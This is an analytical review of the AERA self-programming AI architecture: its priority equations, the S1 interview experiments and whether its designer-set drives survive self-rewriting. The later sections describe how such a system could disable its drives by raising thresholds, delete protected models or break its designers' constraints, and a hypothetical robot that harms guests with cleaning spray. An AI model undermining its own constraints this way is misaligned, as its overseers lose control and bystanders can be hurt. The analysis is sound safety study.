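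After a failed prediction, the procedure produces a *negative precondition*, a model that predicts when another model will fail. The café robot's model A3 predicts that the tray will be on the table once the robot is there. If the prediction fails because a guest's laptop is in the way, the new model predicts that A3 will fail when there is a laptop on the table. A3 does not change, but it now applies in fewer situations.

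Removing inputs that existing models have already processed saves a lot of work. The final design no longer needs the prototype's check for duplicates, which compared new models with old ones by running them on recorded inputs. But this also hides causes that have more than one effect. If the robot already knows that the button rings a bell in the kitchen, pressing the button triggers that model, and step 2 removes the press before the extractor looks for what shut the door, leaving only the false model about the music. Replicode's extractor for changes has no such step, so it could still find the link between the button and the door.

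### Equations 8 to 12: which evidence and which models come first

Nivel and colleagues calculate one priority for adding an input to an extractor's buffer and another for building a model from it. The first depends on how useful the input appears to be:

input utility (Equation 8) = the highest utility for predictions among the models whose left-hand pattern matches the input

If no such model has a positive utility, the input gets a default value between 0 and 1 that the designers set. This gives unfamiliar inputs a chance of getting attention.

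The *learning incentive* measures how much the system has to gain from learning. The system keeps a success rate for each class of predictions, such as all predictions that a tray will be on some table. For predictions, Equation 9 gives:

- change = current success rate − best success rate so far
- learning incentive = −L × change, if the rate has fallen by more than a threshold, and otherwise 0
- buffering priority = learning incentive × the predicting model's utility for goals × input utility

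L is a constant that sets how much learning counts compared with other work. With L at 1 and the threshold at 0.1, the incentive is 0.3 if the success rate for trays has fallen from a best of 0.9 to 0.6.

A model's utility for goals directs learning towards the system's goals. A3 had a utility of 0.64 in the earlier example because a goal depended on it. If no pending goal depended on a model, its utility would be zero, and the system would give no priority to finding out why its predictions failed, however bad they were.

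Suppose the default input utility is 0.2. The report of the laptop matches no model, so its buffering priority is 0.3 × 0.64 × 0.2 = 0.04, far below 0.14, the lowest priority of the four chaining jobs in the café. A report about the kitchen door matches model D, which has a utility of 1, so its buffering priority is 0.19, higher than the priorities of both planning jobs. But if D then runs on the report, the extractor will discard the report in step 2. The equation therefore gives higher priority to inputs that the extractor is likely to discard, while the priority of inputs that could explain the surprise mostly depends on the default utility. The exceptions are inputs that match a useful model that has not run on them, for instance because its job is still waiting.

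Equation 11 gives the priority of building a model after a failed prediction:

- decay = 1 − age of the prediction / learning horizon, or 0 once the prediction is older than the horizon
- extraction priority = learning incentive × the predicting model's utility for goals × decay

With a learning horizon of 60 seconds, a prediction that A3 made 20 seconds ago has a decay value of 0.67 and an extraction priority of 0.13. The formula has no term for the input, so all remaining candidates have the same priority.

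The age is measured from when the model made the prediction, but extraction can't begin until the prediction's deadline. With a 60-second horizon, the system could never learn from the failure of a prediction that looks further ahead, such as that the dishwasher will finish in 90 seconds. Designers therefore need a horizon longer than the time span of any prediction they want the system to learn from.

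### Errors and blind spots in the learning incentive

For goals, Equations 10 and 12 use the model's utility for predictions instead of its utility for goals, and the incentive depends on an unexplained rise in the success rate. As printed, this incentive can never be positive, because the equation subtracts the best success rate up to and including the present from the current one. This gives zero at a new best and a negative number otherwise. Every job for learning from an unexpected success would then have a priority of zero.

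Leaving the present out of the comparison would help only at first. After nine attempts, one more success can't raise a success rate by more than 0.1, so the rise would never exceed the example's threshold. Comparing the current rate with the *lowest* earlier one would mirror the equation for predictions. A class of goals whose success rate had risen from 0.2 to 0.5 would then have an incentive of 0.3.

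The incentive for predictions works as printed, but it reacts slowly. Suppose a class of predictions has been right 90 times out of 100, which is also its best rate. With a threshold of 0.1, the rate must fall below 0.8, which takes 13 failures in a row. Until then, the extractor's buffering jobs have zero priority, even though the evidence may already be there.

The incentive also depends on the order of successes. Suppose two classes of predictions have each been right 3 times out of 10, and the next prediction in each fails, which brings both rates to 0.27. If the first class had its successes at the beginning, its best rate was 1, so its incentive is now 0.73. If the second had its successes at the end, its best rate was 0.3, and a fall of 0.03 is too small to produce an incentive. The system would put much effort into the first class and neglect the second, although their success rates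 are the same. A class of predictions that has always failed would get no incentive.

Nivel and colleagues also describe the priority of learning as proportional to the *rate of change* of the success rate. This differs from Equation 9 when performance drops and then stays low. If the success rate for trays settles at 0.6, its rate of change is zero and learning stops, while under Equation 9 the incentive remains at 0.3. Equation 9 seems better here, because a robot that drops four trays in ten still has something to learn.

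### Abstraction and the bus to the university

A new model contains only variables, so it applies to too many cases. In the bus example, the initial model predicts that any bus, whatever its colour, number or licence plate, goes to Reykjavik University. The system keeps this model after its first failures, because deleting it would lose what is right about it. It then learns preconditions from the buses on which the model succeeded or failed.

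The first yellow number 19 to arrive produces a precondition with its exact details, and the second leads to the more general precondition described earlier, which accepts any plate. Nivel and colleagues give the general precondition a reliability of 2/3, which is the number of successes (two) divided by one more than the number of cases (three).

The system forms a negative precondition in the same way from the yellow number 14 and number 15 buses, which go elsewhere. They differ in both number and plate, so the system concludes that yellow buses in general don't go to the university. This precondition has been right about two of the four buses, which gives it a reliability of 2/5.

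Nivel and colleagues also lower the reliability of the positive precondition to 2/5, because they now count all four buses. This ties it with the negative precondition. Both match the next yellow number 19, so the system adds another model that blocks the negative one for that line. The tie seems unnecessary, because the positive precondition made no prediction about numbers 14 and 15. Under the ordinary reliability formula, it would have stayed at 2/3, above the negative one.

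The system can also correct its overly narrow precondition about colour. When no precondition allows a model to run, the executive still has it predict silently. If a red number 19 then arrives at the university, the prediction succeeds unexpectedly, and the system produces a precondition in which the colour is also a variable.

Attention can simplify the knowledge further. Because the plate has proved irrelevant, the system stops looking for it, and the original model, which needs a plate, can no longer run. The system may still reach the university on a yellow number 19. No model predicted that success, so the extractor builds a new one with only colour and number. This single model with two variables can then replace four models with three variables each, and it needs less computing time and fewer inputs. However, the system must be able to learn from the unexpected success of a goal,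 and the incentive as printed would prevent that.

The report on the architecture describes another way to generalise. Each model stores the range of values on which it has worked and predicts silently outside that range. A successful silent prediction widens the range, and a failed one does not count against the model.

### The life of a model

A new model starts with a reliability of zero, below any threshold for normal use, so it can't contribute much until it has had some successes. The bus example suggests a way around this, since the preconditions in that example get credit for the cases the system built them from. A model with one success in one case has a reliability of 0.5, and one with ten successes in ten cases has 0.91.

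The difference affects how far the system can reason with a new model. If the likelihood threshold is 0.4, a chain of two new models has a likelihood of 0.25, so the system stops there. A new model followed by the proven one has a likelihood of 0.45, so the chain can continue. The system can therefore test new models on direct observations, but at first it rarely uses them in long plans.

After that, two thresholds decide the model's fate. Suppose they are 0.4 and 0.2:

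| Stage | New model, right once in its only case | Proven model, right in 10 out of 10 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Normal use | Reliability of 0.5 | Reliability of 0.91 |
| Silent monitoring, below 0.4 | After 1 failure | After 15 failures in a row |
| Deletion, below 0.2 | After 4 failures in a row | After 40 failures in a row |

If the new model fails once, its reliability falls to 0.33, but one correct silent prediction raises it to 0.5 and returns it to normal use. The table's numbers for a proven model show why the executive bases such switches on a temporary reliability.

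In the Replicode specification, strong models, which have a good record over many predictions, are exempt from deletion. When a strong model starts to fail, the executive keeps it on the assumption that circumstances have changed, so that the model is available when they change back. A café robot could keep its models of the summer terrace through the winter this way. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* describes no such exemption, and its system can also delete models solely because it has not used them for a long time.

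Replicode also keeps two lists to stop extractors from building certain models. The Black List contains models that have failed, so that the system doesn't waste time rebuilding them. The White List contains strong models, so that the system doesn't learn a second copy of one that is currently inactive. The Black List could cause problems in a changing environment. If the button behind the bar was broken when the robot first learned about it, the correct model would fail and go on the list, and the rule as stated would stop the robot from relearning it after someone repaired the button.

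The most dependable models can also leave the changeable memory through *compaction*. A supervising system finds groups of these models that always produce the same results from the same inputs and replaces them with compiled code, which runs faster but is less flexible. It keeps the original models and restores them if the compiled code stops working well. Models that other chains of reasoning also use stay in the changeable memory.

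### What the system fails to learn

The system's current goals influence learning at several points. Auto Focus discards inputs unrelated to goals and predictions, extractors exist mainly for goals and predictions, and a model's utility affects how much priority the system gives to learning from that model's mistakes. This keeps the system from learning irrelevant regularities, but it also limits what it can learn for future goals. If someone later asks the café robot to water the plants, it may have learned nothing about the task, even after months in the same room as a waiter who did it.

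The prototype showed this limitation when it took the role of interviewer. It had watched an interviewer give a series of tasks, but its designers had to write the list of tasks by hand. According to Nivel and colleagues, the system had no goal that would have led it to assemble one. They suggested adding a model to make the system imitate the interviewer when it had no better reason to act.

Even for its current goals, the system can miss useful knowledge. If a slow route reaches table 4 as predicted, the extractor stops at its first step and doesn't look for a faster route. If the robot has never reached a goal, it has no success to explain. AERA doesn't experiment, so it has to wait until the goal comes about by accident or someone else achieves it. Watching people is valuable because they can achieve goals that the system can't yet achieve itself.

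The extra process for learning links between events with no value in common, such as an alarm sound and a flashing light, uses only inputs that *all* the active extractors have collected. A robot with many different goals would have few such inputs, perhaps none. Replicode's extractor for changes avoids this limitation by using inputs that *any* active extractor for a goal or prediction has collected.

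Learning from observation also makes it hard to tell causes from coincidences. Suppose the café's lights dim every evening, and guests order wine soon after. A model that predicts wine orders from dimmed lights could be right 30 times out of 30 and have a reliability of 0.97. If the robot's goal were to sell wine, backward chaining would produce the sub-goal of dimming the lights, even at noon. The prediction would then fail, but the model's reliability would drop only to 0.94. The success rate for this class of predictions would also drop too little to create an incentive to learn the exception. A goal can therefore direct the system to a relevant regularity without ensuring that it learns how to achieve the goal.

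The published code demonstrates or documents only part of the goal-directed design. In the README's checklist, IIIM ticks learning from changes, learning from failed predictions that something would happen, and using deleted models to avoid building them again. It ticks learning from a goal's unexpected success only for goals that something should *not* happen. It leaves the "not pass-through" form of Auto Focus unticked, which suggests that the working version lets all inputs through. If so, the published program is less likely than the 2013 design to miss a smoke alarm, but its learning is also less closely tied to its goals.

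## What the experiments with AERA show

AERA's main tests are two experiments from 2013, in which an agent called S1 learned to conduct an interview by watching two people do it. Nivel and colleagues describe both experiments in the report that gives the formulas for job priority. They chose an interview because it combines speech, gestures and the handling of objects, on time scales from parts of a sentence to the whole conversation. They were not trying to create a lifelike virtual host.

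### The prototype before S1

AERA's prototype had already taken both roles in a simpler interview, but with more help from its designers. Nivel and colleagues wrote its attention control by hand, and this control did not change with experience. It treated goals, predictions and records of their outcomes as targets, and looked for relevant data among the objects within two references of a target. The prototype's executive processed inputs in order of saliency and ran models in order of activation. This ranking was simpler than the later one, which used urgency and expected value.

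Hand-written programs also parsed the prototype's speech, because it could not learn words. These programs had to refer by name to states the prototype had learned, such as an object being in the same position as a hand, so the designers had to copy those states into the seed. Not counting these copies, the prototype started with 5 states and models and learned 16, or 76% of the total. Counting them, it started with 13 and learned 8, or 38%. S1 was a clear advance because it learned to use language from observation.

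### The virtual interview

The two people saw each other on screen as avatars, with a desk and some objects between them. Motion sensors tracked their heads and arms, and the avatars copied their movements almost instantly. S1 received the positions of the avatars' body parts, time-stamped words from a commercial speech recogniser, and measurements of pitch and silence, so it did not have to interpret raw sound or video. After observing the two people for a period, S1 replaced one of them and conducted the interview with the other.

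The seed contained commands for moving a hand, grabbing, releasing and pointing, and models of what these commands do. It also had a few drives, such as pleasing the interviewer, and categories for an object's type and colour and for an actor's role and speech. *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language*, a 2014 conference paper by Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues on the same experiments, adds that S1 started without any grammar or words.

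Two of S1's developers played the interviewer and the interviewee. They improvised within an agreed range of behaviour and tried not to make mistakes.

In the first experiment, the desk held two blue cubes, a red cube, a blue sphere and a red sphere. The interviewer gave instructions such as "take a blue cube" and "put it there", and the interviewee carried them out in silence. S1 learned that it could get an object moved by asking the other person to move it. It also learned to grab an object before moving it, and to point when saying "there".

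In the second experiment, the objects were a can, a glass bottle, a plastic bottle, a cardboard box, a newspaper and a wooden cube. The interviewer asked what they were made of and how to recycle them, and the interviewee gave answers such as "Glass is made by melting together several minerals." S1 learned to construct questions and answers like these, to look at or pick up the object being discussed, and to take turns without long pauses.

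| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Moving blocks on request | Discussing how to recycle objects |
| Who speaks | Interviewer only | Both |
| Vocabulary | About a dozen words | 100 words |
| Observation | About 2.5 minutes, 17 turns | About 20 hours, 8,000 turns |
| Test recordings | About 10 minutes | About 15 minutes |
| Errors found | 0 | 0 |

The vocabulary grew about eightfold from the first experiment to the second, but the observation time grew 480-fold. Nivel and colleagues attribute the increase in observation time to the much larger number of ways to combine words into sentences. Two experiments are too few to show how learning time increases with difficulty, and the developers say it is too early to claim that AERA scales.

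### How much an error-free score shows

Nivel and colleagues had predicted only that S1 would learn some of the behaviour, so its performance exceeded their expectations. But the absence of errors is less surprising because, according to the 2014 paper, they let S1 observe until it could perform in either role without making mistakes. The main measurement is therefore how long S1 took to reach that point.

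The test recordings show that S1 could keep up this standard, but they are short. A turn took about 9 seconds in both experiments, so 15 minutes contain about 100 turns, perhaps half of them S1's. If S1 made no errors in 50 independent turns, its true error rate could still be as high as 6%, at 95% confidence. The 2013 report describes the recordings of the second experiment as "tens of minutes each", which would lower this limit.

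The developers looked for errors by inspecting the videos and by using t-pattern analysis, which searches recorded behaviour for events that recur in the same order and at similar intervals. For example, the interviewee puts down an object and the interviewer then says "thank you". Experienced coders labelled the events, and a pattern had to occur at least three times to count. In the second experiment, one pattern of 49 events appeared whether two humans talked, S1 interviewed a human or a human interviewed S1. It covered 77% of the combined recording time.

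This is good evidence that S1 reproduced the rhythm of the interviews. It is little evidence that S1's answers were correct, because a prompt wrong answer fits the pattern of question and answer as well as a right one. The evidence for correctness is the developers' own inspection. The analysis also showed that the human pairs produced more complex patterns than S1 did, and that S1 took turns slightly more slowly in the second experiment.

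The significance levels reported for the first experiment are inconsistent. Nivel and colleagues state that the patterns they list were significant at the 0.0005 level, but the list gives levels of 0.005 and 0.05. A search through many possible patterns can easily turn up a few at the 0.05 level by chance.

It is also unclear how S1 would have performed with other people. In the second experiment, its test partner was one of the two developers it had watched for 20 hours. Nivel and colleagues expect its skills to carry over to a wider audience, because the developers were not trained actors and had no script. But the developers' questions and answers were always correct and consistent, and the 2014 paper says that S1 would have needed well over 20 hours to learn from incorrect language. Neither account reports how many of S1's own sentences were new, so readers cannot tell how much it generalised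 and how much it repeated.

### What "it" refers to

Two of the results bear directly on attention. First, according to Nivel and colleagues, S1 learned that "it" in instructions such as "put it there" refers to the object that draws the most attention, as measured by the priority of the jobs concerning that object.

Suppose the interviewer has asked for a blue cube. S1 has learned that someone must pick up the cube before moving it, and that moving it leads to the interviewer's thanks. S1's most valuable goals at that moment concern the cube, so jobs about the cube have the highest priority. When the interviewer says "put it there", S1 takes "it" to mean the cube.

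If this explanation is right, S1 used its own ranking of work to figure out what someone else meant, and attention helped it understand language as well as save computing time. But S1's behaviour doesn't prove this, because the object with the highest priority in these interviews was normally also the one the interviewer had just named and the interviewee had just picked up. An agent that took "it" to mean the last object named would have behaved the same way. To tell the two explanations apart, the interviewer would have to mention another object in passing before saying "put it there".

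The learned models could settle the question, but Nivel and colleagues describe the result without printing the model for "it". They also do not explain in their results how S1's models could refer to job priorities. The prototype had a ready-made attribute for this, "most salient", which appeared in states such as "the most salient object is in a hand". If S1's seed had a similar attribute, S1 only had to learn to connect a word with it, which is much easier than discovering that attention was relevant. The published summaries of the seed do not mention such an attribute.

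### Interrupting a slow speaker

For the second result, the developers put a time limit on the interview. S1 first watched the human interviewer interrupt the interviewee when time was about to run out. When S1 took over as interviewer, the human interviewee deliberately spent longer than usual on the first questions, which S1 had never seen before. S1 predicted that the interview would overrun and its goals would therefore fail, and interrupted the interviewee.

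Here S1 applied what it had learned to a new situation, rather than just copying an action at the point in the interview where it had seen it. A prediction about the whole interview also changed what it did within a few seconds. AERA's combination of planning and prediction should produce this kind of behaviour.

It is less clear what the ranking of jobs contributed. Urgency rises as a deadline approaches, so jobs related to finishing on time would have gained priority. But if the processors had time for all the waiting jobs, S1 could have predicted the overrun and planned the interruption whatever order the jobs ran in.

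The interruption may also have involved a conflict between goals. The seed for the second experiment rewarded the interviewer for getting the interviewee to speak, which an interruption stops. Under the 2013 rules for commitment, S1 would have interrupted if finishing on time had a higher expected value than letting the answer continue, or if it failed to predict the conflict. Nivel and colleagues do not report the expected values or how often they repeated the test, so the result doesn't show how S1 weighs competing goals.

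### What the experiments leave untested

Nivel and colleagues report no run with the value-driven ranking switched off, so we cannot tell how much of S1's success came from attention and how much from its models, its seed or the regularity of the interviews.

The ranking also matters only when there is more work than the system can do in time. Nivel and colleagues give no figures for S1's processor load or the share of jobs it cancelled, but they say the prototype needed only "minimal computing resources". If S1 also needed few resources, its attention mechanism did little except filter out irrelevant inputs.

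A direct test would play the same recordings to two copies of S1 with the same seed. One would rank its jobs by value and the other would process them in order of arrival. The experimenters could reduce the number of processors step by step and compare how long each copy took to learn and how many deadlines it missed. AERA's executive already measures waiting times and cancelled jobs, which would provide much of the necessary data.

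Nivel and colleagues suggest a different experiment, comparing AERA with Pei Wang's NARS. This would be useful for choosing between the two systems, but it would not isolate the effect of AERA's ranking, because the systems differ in their logic and treatment of time as well as in attention.

Several questions about goals also remain open:

- **Self-control.** S1 did not use AERA's self-control, so the experiments give no evidence about how the system would adjust its thresholds or suspend drives when overloaded.
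- **Shortcuts.** The interviewer's thanks stood in for the drive to please the interviewer, and S1 earned them by doing what the interviewer asked. No reported trial offered S1 an easier way to get thanked that would have defeated the purpose of the drive.
- **Long-term operation.** S1 spent the 20 hours of the second experiment observing, in sessions of several minutes, and the recordings of S1 acting last only minutes. They cannot show whether drives keep their influence after months of learning.

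The experiments also cover only one kind of task. AERA's home page says the system demonstrates "domain-independent" learning and that its agents "excel at handling novelty". AERA's way of representing knowledge is independent of the subject, but both experiments were interviews, and the slow interviewee is the clearest example of novelty in them. Groups in the HUMANOBS project also studied the video games Pong and Sokoban. They used other architectures designed for those studies, so their results are not tests of AERA, although Nivel and colleagues incorporated most of those results into its final design.

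### Later work

The open-source code does not yet document some of what S1 needed, including the ability to learn when one of its goals is met unexpectedly. The AERA README mentions a simplified version of Pong among its examples, but no interview.

Newer papers in the project's list of publications cover subjects such as transferring knowledge between tasks (2020) and generating explanations (2023). The last title in the list to mention attention dates from 2014, but *Causal reasoning over probabilistic uncertainty* (Eberding and Thórisson, 2023) also proposes an extension of AERA's attention.

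Their proposal deals with imprecise sensors and motors. The likelihoods in the 2013 design do not express how far a measured position might be from the real one. Eberding and Thórisson attach a second model to each causal model to calculate this uncertainty. For a single quantity, the calculation is:

new variance = *f*² × old variance + *c*² × variance of the command + process noise

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures the typical error. The factor *f* is the effect of the old value on the new one, and *c* is the effect of the command. Process noise covers other random disturbances, which Eberding and Thórisson leave out for now.

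Suppose the café robot's position estimate has a standard deviation of 3 cm, and each movement adds an error with a standard deviation of 4 cm. The robot's new position is the old one plus the distance travelled, so *f* and *c* are both 1. After one movement the variance is 9 + 16 = 25, so the standard deviation is 5 cm. After a second movement without a new observation, the variance is 41 and the standard deviation is 6.4 cm. If the robot needs a standard deviation of at most 5 cm to pass between two tables, it should check its position between the movements.

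The system can also calculate backward from a goal. For a movement to end with an uncertainty of at most 5 cm, the robot's starting position can be uncertain by at most 3 cm, because subtracting the command's variance of 16 from the allowed 25 leaves 9. The printed backward formula subtracts the command's variance without rescaling it, which works here but gives the wrong result whenever *f* is not 1 or −1.

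With these calculations, AERA could pay close attention to the quantities that might make a plan fail and monitor the others less often. The 2013 formulas for job priority have no term for the precision a plan requires. Eberding and Thórisson illustrate their method with a robot that must pass between forbidden areas. If one long movement would be too imprecise, the robot makes several shorter ones and observes its position after each. The example shows how the method should work, but it is not an experiment. The method assumes that all the quantities are continuous and directly measurable, that they change linearly, and that their errors follow a normal distribution.

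## Which parts of the system may be rewritten

S1 acted for only minutes at a time, so the experiments cannot show whether the goals in AERA's seed keep control of a system that rewrites itself for months. The case that they do rests on the design. Nivel and colleagues do not set it out in one place, but their 2013 reports contain an argument with three premises:

1. The system cannot rewrite the part of itself that manages its motivations.
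2. The system ranks all its work by its goals, and every goal descends from a drive.
3. Changes to the code are small, new code starts with a low reliability, and the system keeps it only if experience supports it.

If all three premises hold, the drives stay as the designers wrote them and determine what the system works on and learns, and no single change can do much damage. Whether the ranking keeps following the drives depends on what happens as the system runs. The other two premises concern the system's design, so readers can check them against the documents.

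### What is fixed and what can change

In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel and colleagues explain why the system must not rewrite the management of its motivations: it might then break the constraints its designers imposed. They define the system's motivation as its drives together with its top-level models. But they state the exclusion as a requirement and describe no mechanism that enforces it. The rest of the system varies widely in how much it can change:

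| Part | Can it change while the system runs? |
|---|---|
| The executive's procedures for chaining, scheduling, scoring predictions and building models | No |
| The templates for equations in new models | No |
| The software that runs sensors and motors | No, but the system can learn to filter what the sensors report |
| Drives and top-level models | The designers rule out rewriting, but a supervising system can switch drives off |
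| Other models in the seed | Yes, they can lose reliability, and learned preconditions can block them |
| Learned models and composite states | Yes, the system adds and deletes them |
| Thresholds for likelihood and reliability | Yes, models can change them by command |

In Replicode, no program can alter an existing object, so a ban on editing the drives would be redundant. A system rewrites itself by adding new objects and by removing or disabling old ones. To protect the drives, the designers have to prevent the system from adding new drives and from removing or disabling existing ones.

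The design does best at preventing the system from adding drives. Fixed procedures in the executive create every kind of program except models and composite states. A learned model can produce only predictions, assumptions and sub-goals, and none of the learning procedures writes a drive or a program that issues one.

It is less clear which models the system may delete. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* describes a clean-up routine that deletes the least recently used models, and it gives a successful prediction as an example of use. Top-level models in Replicode never make predictions, so by this measure they would be among the first deleted, and a working system has to exempt them.

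The prototype code in Nivel and colleagues' report on the architecture shows one way the system could protect some of its models. The models for handling objects have an unlimited lifetime and a saliency of zero, so the executive can run them but other programs cannot take them as inputs. This protection is weak because any program in the same group can request a higher saliency.

The system can most easily undermine a drive by disabling it. It can switch drives off when it is overloaded, and its models can also make drives ineffective through the thresholds they control. Suppose the designers give the café robot's drive for tidiness a likelihood of 0.5, and a model raises the likelihood threshold to 0.6 to save time. The drive can no longer match any pattern, although its code is intact. Excluding drives from rewriting therefore protects their content better than their effect. The executive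 could refuse to raise the threshold above the lowest likelihood of any drive, but sub-goals would still drop out as the threshold rose.

### A supervisor that modifies the seed

The report on the architecture appears to contradict the exclusion outright. It divides AERA into a Domain System, which acts in the world, and a Meta-System, which builds, revises and compresses the Domain System's models. Nivel and colleagues write in the introduction that the Meta-System modifies the Domain System's code, "including the Masterplan", which is the seed and contains the initial goals.

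Most of the conflict arises because the report combines text from three successive releases. In the general design, the system was to learn much of its own attention control and even parts of its learning procedure. It would also merge models with a long record of success into the Masterplan, a long-term memory that it would rarely revise. The developers kept the Meta-System fixed in the prototype because they did not want both systems to evolve at the same time. Learning and planning are also fixed in the final architecture, and the developers left changes to them for the long term.

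"Modifying the Masterplan" therefore seems to mean mainly adding proven models to it, and the exclusion fits the later, narrower design. But the general design has no rule that stops the Meta-System from rewriting the drives, so a designer who implemented it would have to add one.

Merging learned models into the seed also risks keeping models that later become wrong. The café robot's model that predicts wine orders from dimmed lights was right 30 times out of 30, so it could qualify for the Masterplan, where the system would rarely check it again. Nivel and colleagues wanted a way to detect when changes in the world had made such a model wrong, but had not designed one.

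If the supervisor is also an instance of AERA, it needs its own drives, and these need the same protection. Adding another supervisor would only move the problem up a level, so some level must include a part that no learned code can change.

According to the AERA website's FAQ, the processes behind operational and semantic closure "cannot be modified by anyone else but the system itself". Semantic closure is the system's control over its own reorganisation, so this sentence, read literally, implies that the system could change how it controls that reorganisation. The developers probably meant only to rule out outside interference, since the same sentence appears in the report on the architecture, which describes learning and planning as fixed.

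On balance, the final 2013 design supports the first premise for the content of the drives, mostly because of limits on what the learning procedures can write, and much less because of any lock on the drives themselves.

### Proof before a change, or experience after it

The third premise replaces a much stricter test, the proof of benefit that a Gödel machine needs before each change. In Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines*, this proof starts from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code and a utility function, which measures how well the machine is doing. The machine can rewrite all of its code, even the part that searches for proofs. It needs no fixed core to protect its goals, because a change that served the utility function badly would never pass the test.

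Nivel and Thórisson had objected in 2009 that this requires a complete formal description of the machine and its task. In *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement*, Nivel and colleagues add several practical objections:

- Someone has to write a first version of the program, and a utility function, that are general enough for real tasks.
- The search for useful rewrites needs either very powerful axioms, which demand great foresight from the programmer, or an impractical amount of computing. Schmidhuber's original procedure lists theorems one after another until one of them happens to recommend a rewrite.
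- The proof has to show that making the change is better than continuing to search, and that all the later rewrites will remain beneficial too.
- The theory is so abstract that it gives no hint about which part of the program to improve.

Nobody had built a Gödel machine when the paper was written. AERA finds its changes with much less computation, by guessing the causes of surprises and testing those guesses as models.

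Nivel and colleagues allow additions at any time because a new model will very probably have a lower reliability than established ones, so it will not affect the system much until enough evidence supports it. They also allow deletions at any time, because the executive deletes a model only after it has performed badly, and they expect several better candidates to replace it immediately. That expectation is optimistic because the candidates are untested guesses, and after a failed prediction the extractor builds preconditions that restrict the old model rather than building a better one.

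The AERA report concludes that AERA, unlike the Gödel machine, "doesn't need shielding against destructive rewriting". But the same report excludes motivations from rewriting, which is a form of shielding. The two statements are compatible only if the first covers just ordinary models, whose errors the system is supposed to survive and correct.

Nivel and colleagues concede that the system's changes to itself will be useless if the environment supplies too little information, or is too deceptive or hostile. This is one reason they want to add curiosity, which would lead the system to actively improve its knowledge. But a deceptive environment can also make the changes harmful, and curiosity adds risks because the system would take actions whose results it does not yet know.

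### Errors that experience cannot undo

A system that learns from its mistakes must avoid those that would destroy it or kill people around it. Suppose the café robot sees a waiter spray a dirty table from a white bottle, and the table is then clean. The robot builds a model in which spraying a surface makes it clean. Like every new model, this one contains only variables, so it also applies to a kitchen worktop with uncovered bread on it.

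The low starting reliability gives little protection here. With one success in one case, the model has a reliability of 0.5. If the goal of having a clean worktop has a likelihood of 0.9, the sub-goal of spraying gets 0.45, which passes a threshold of 0.4. Low reliability would hold the new model back if an established one could do the job instead, but the robot has no other model for cleaning. It also has no model that predicts harm, so the rules for commitment allow it to spray.

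The worktop does become clean, as the model predicted, so the model's reliability rises to 0.67. Hours later, the guests who eat the bread fall ill. The executive rates models by whether their predictions come true, not by whether the results are good, so experience can strengthen a harmful model. The robot may eventually learn a precondition about uncovered food, but this correction to its code would come too late to help the guests.

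Eliezer Yudkowsky, who works on the theory of safe AI, objects more generally that statistical testing is unsuitable for changes that could cause catastrophic failure. He argues this in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that presented *Tiling Agents*, his 2013 paper with Marcello Herreshoff about systems that approve their own successors. In his view, a proof is meant to keep each change from adding a separate chance of catastrophe, not to provide absolute certainty.

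Some invented numbers show why this matters. If every change has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the risk of at least one is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

after *n* changes. This comes to about 10% after 1,000 changes and 63% after 10,000. Most of AERA's changes would be far less dangerous, but a system that holds thousands of models and has discarded many more goes through a great many changes.

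Yudkowsky also answers part of the complaint that nobody can describe the world completely. He argues that a system will at first modify itself inside a computer chip, which is highly predictable. A proof about the code does not need to describe the café. It might show that a change leaves the system's goals intact, though it cannot show that spraying the bread is harmless.

His examples of dangerous changes are changes to the code that represents or interprets goals. AERA prevents its learning procedures from changing that code, if the exclusion works. The third premise therefore depends heavily on the first. Trying out a new model to see how it performs is reasonable when a bad model would result in a spilled drink, but much less so when the change affects what the system is trying to achieve.

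### Why proof has difficulties of its own

*Tiling Agents* also describes an obstacle to the proof-based approach. Suppose an agent acts only if it can prove, in some formal system T, that the action serves its goal. It wants to build a successor that follows the same rule. The agent cannot foresee everything the successor will do, but it knows that the successor will have proved in T that each action serves the goal. To approve the successor, it therefore needs the general principle that whatever T proves is true.

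A theorem by the logician Martin Löb stands in the way. Writing □φ for "T proves φ", it states:

if T proves (□φ → φ), then T proves φ

T can prove "if I prove φ, then φ is true" only for statements it can prove anyway. If T proved this for every statement, it would prove every statement, including false ones. The agent can still approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system, but that successor could only approve a successor whose system is weaker still, and so on.

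*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) examines the same problem for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Agents that use a standard mathematical theory cannot justify even obviously correct changes to themselves. If an added axiom lets each version trust later ones, the agents can justify terrible decisions. For example, an agent that has to press a button on some day, no matter which, can decide not to press it today because tomorrow's version will. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, so the button is never pressed. The paper offers partial solutions.

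AERA avoids this obstacle because it does not require a proof that a changed version of itself is trustworthy, but it therefore lacks that guarantee. Its designers could still try to prove that no command from a learned model can delete a drive or switch it off. This narrower proof would concern only the fixed executive, so it would not require a description of the café or a system that trusts its own reasoning. The design requires that motivations be excluded from rewriting, and the proof would verify that the executive enforces this.

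### Education, pressure tests and a weak start

Some of AERA's developers later defended learning from experience at more length. In *Growing Recursive Self-Improvers* (2016), Bas Steunebrink, Thórisson and Schmidhuber argue that the debate usually focuses on whether a system can prove that a proposed change is beneficial and safe, when the more important question is how the system comes up with changes and becomes able to evaluate them. They propose a class of systems called experience-based AI, or EXPAI, whose designers would concentrate on educating the system instead of relying on proofs. Schmidhuber's own Gödel machine requires proofs of this kind.

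In slides from a talk, Steunebrink (2017) says that changes to such a system should be fine-grained, additive, tentative, rated over time and revertible. AERA's models largely fit this description. In *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink*, a profile published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that funds research on the risks of AI, he argues against proof because designers cannot foresee the environments a system will face, so a proof that holds in the laboratory may not apply outside it.

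Steunebrink recommends many pressure tests over time to find out whether a system respects its constraints. For example, experimenters could give the café robot shorter and shorter deadlines and watch whether it still slowed down near guests. Such tests would suit AERA well because its constraints compete with its other goals, and a test without pressure would never show which take priority. The tests cannot cover every situation. The robot also keeps changing after it passes them, so experimenters would have to repeat them for as long as it learns.

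Steunebrink, who co-wrote both 2013 reports, did not regard the problem as solved. The Future of Life Institute supported his research with $196,650, and the summary on its project page, *Experience-based AI (EXPAI)*, warns that highly intelligent machines may use self-modification to break their designers' constraints.

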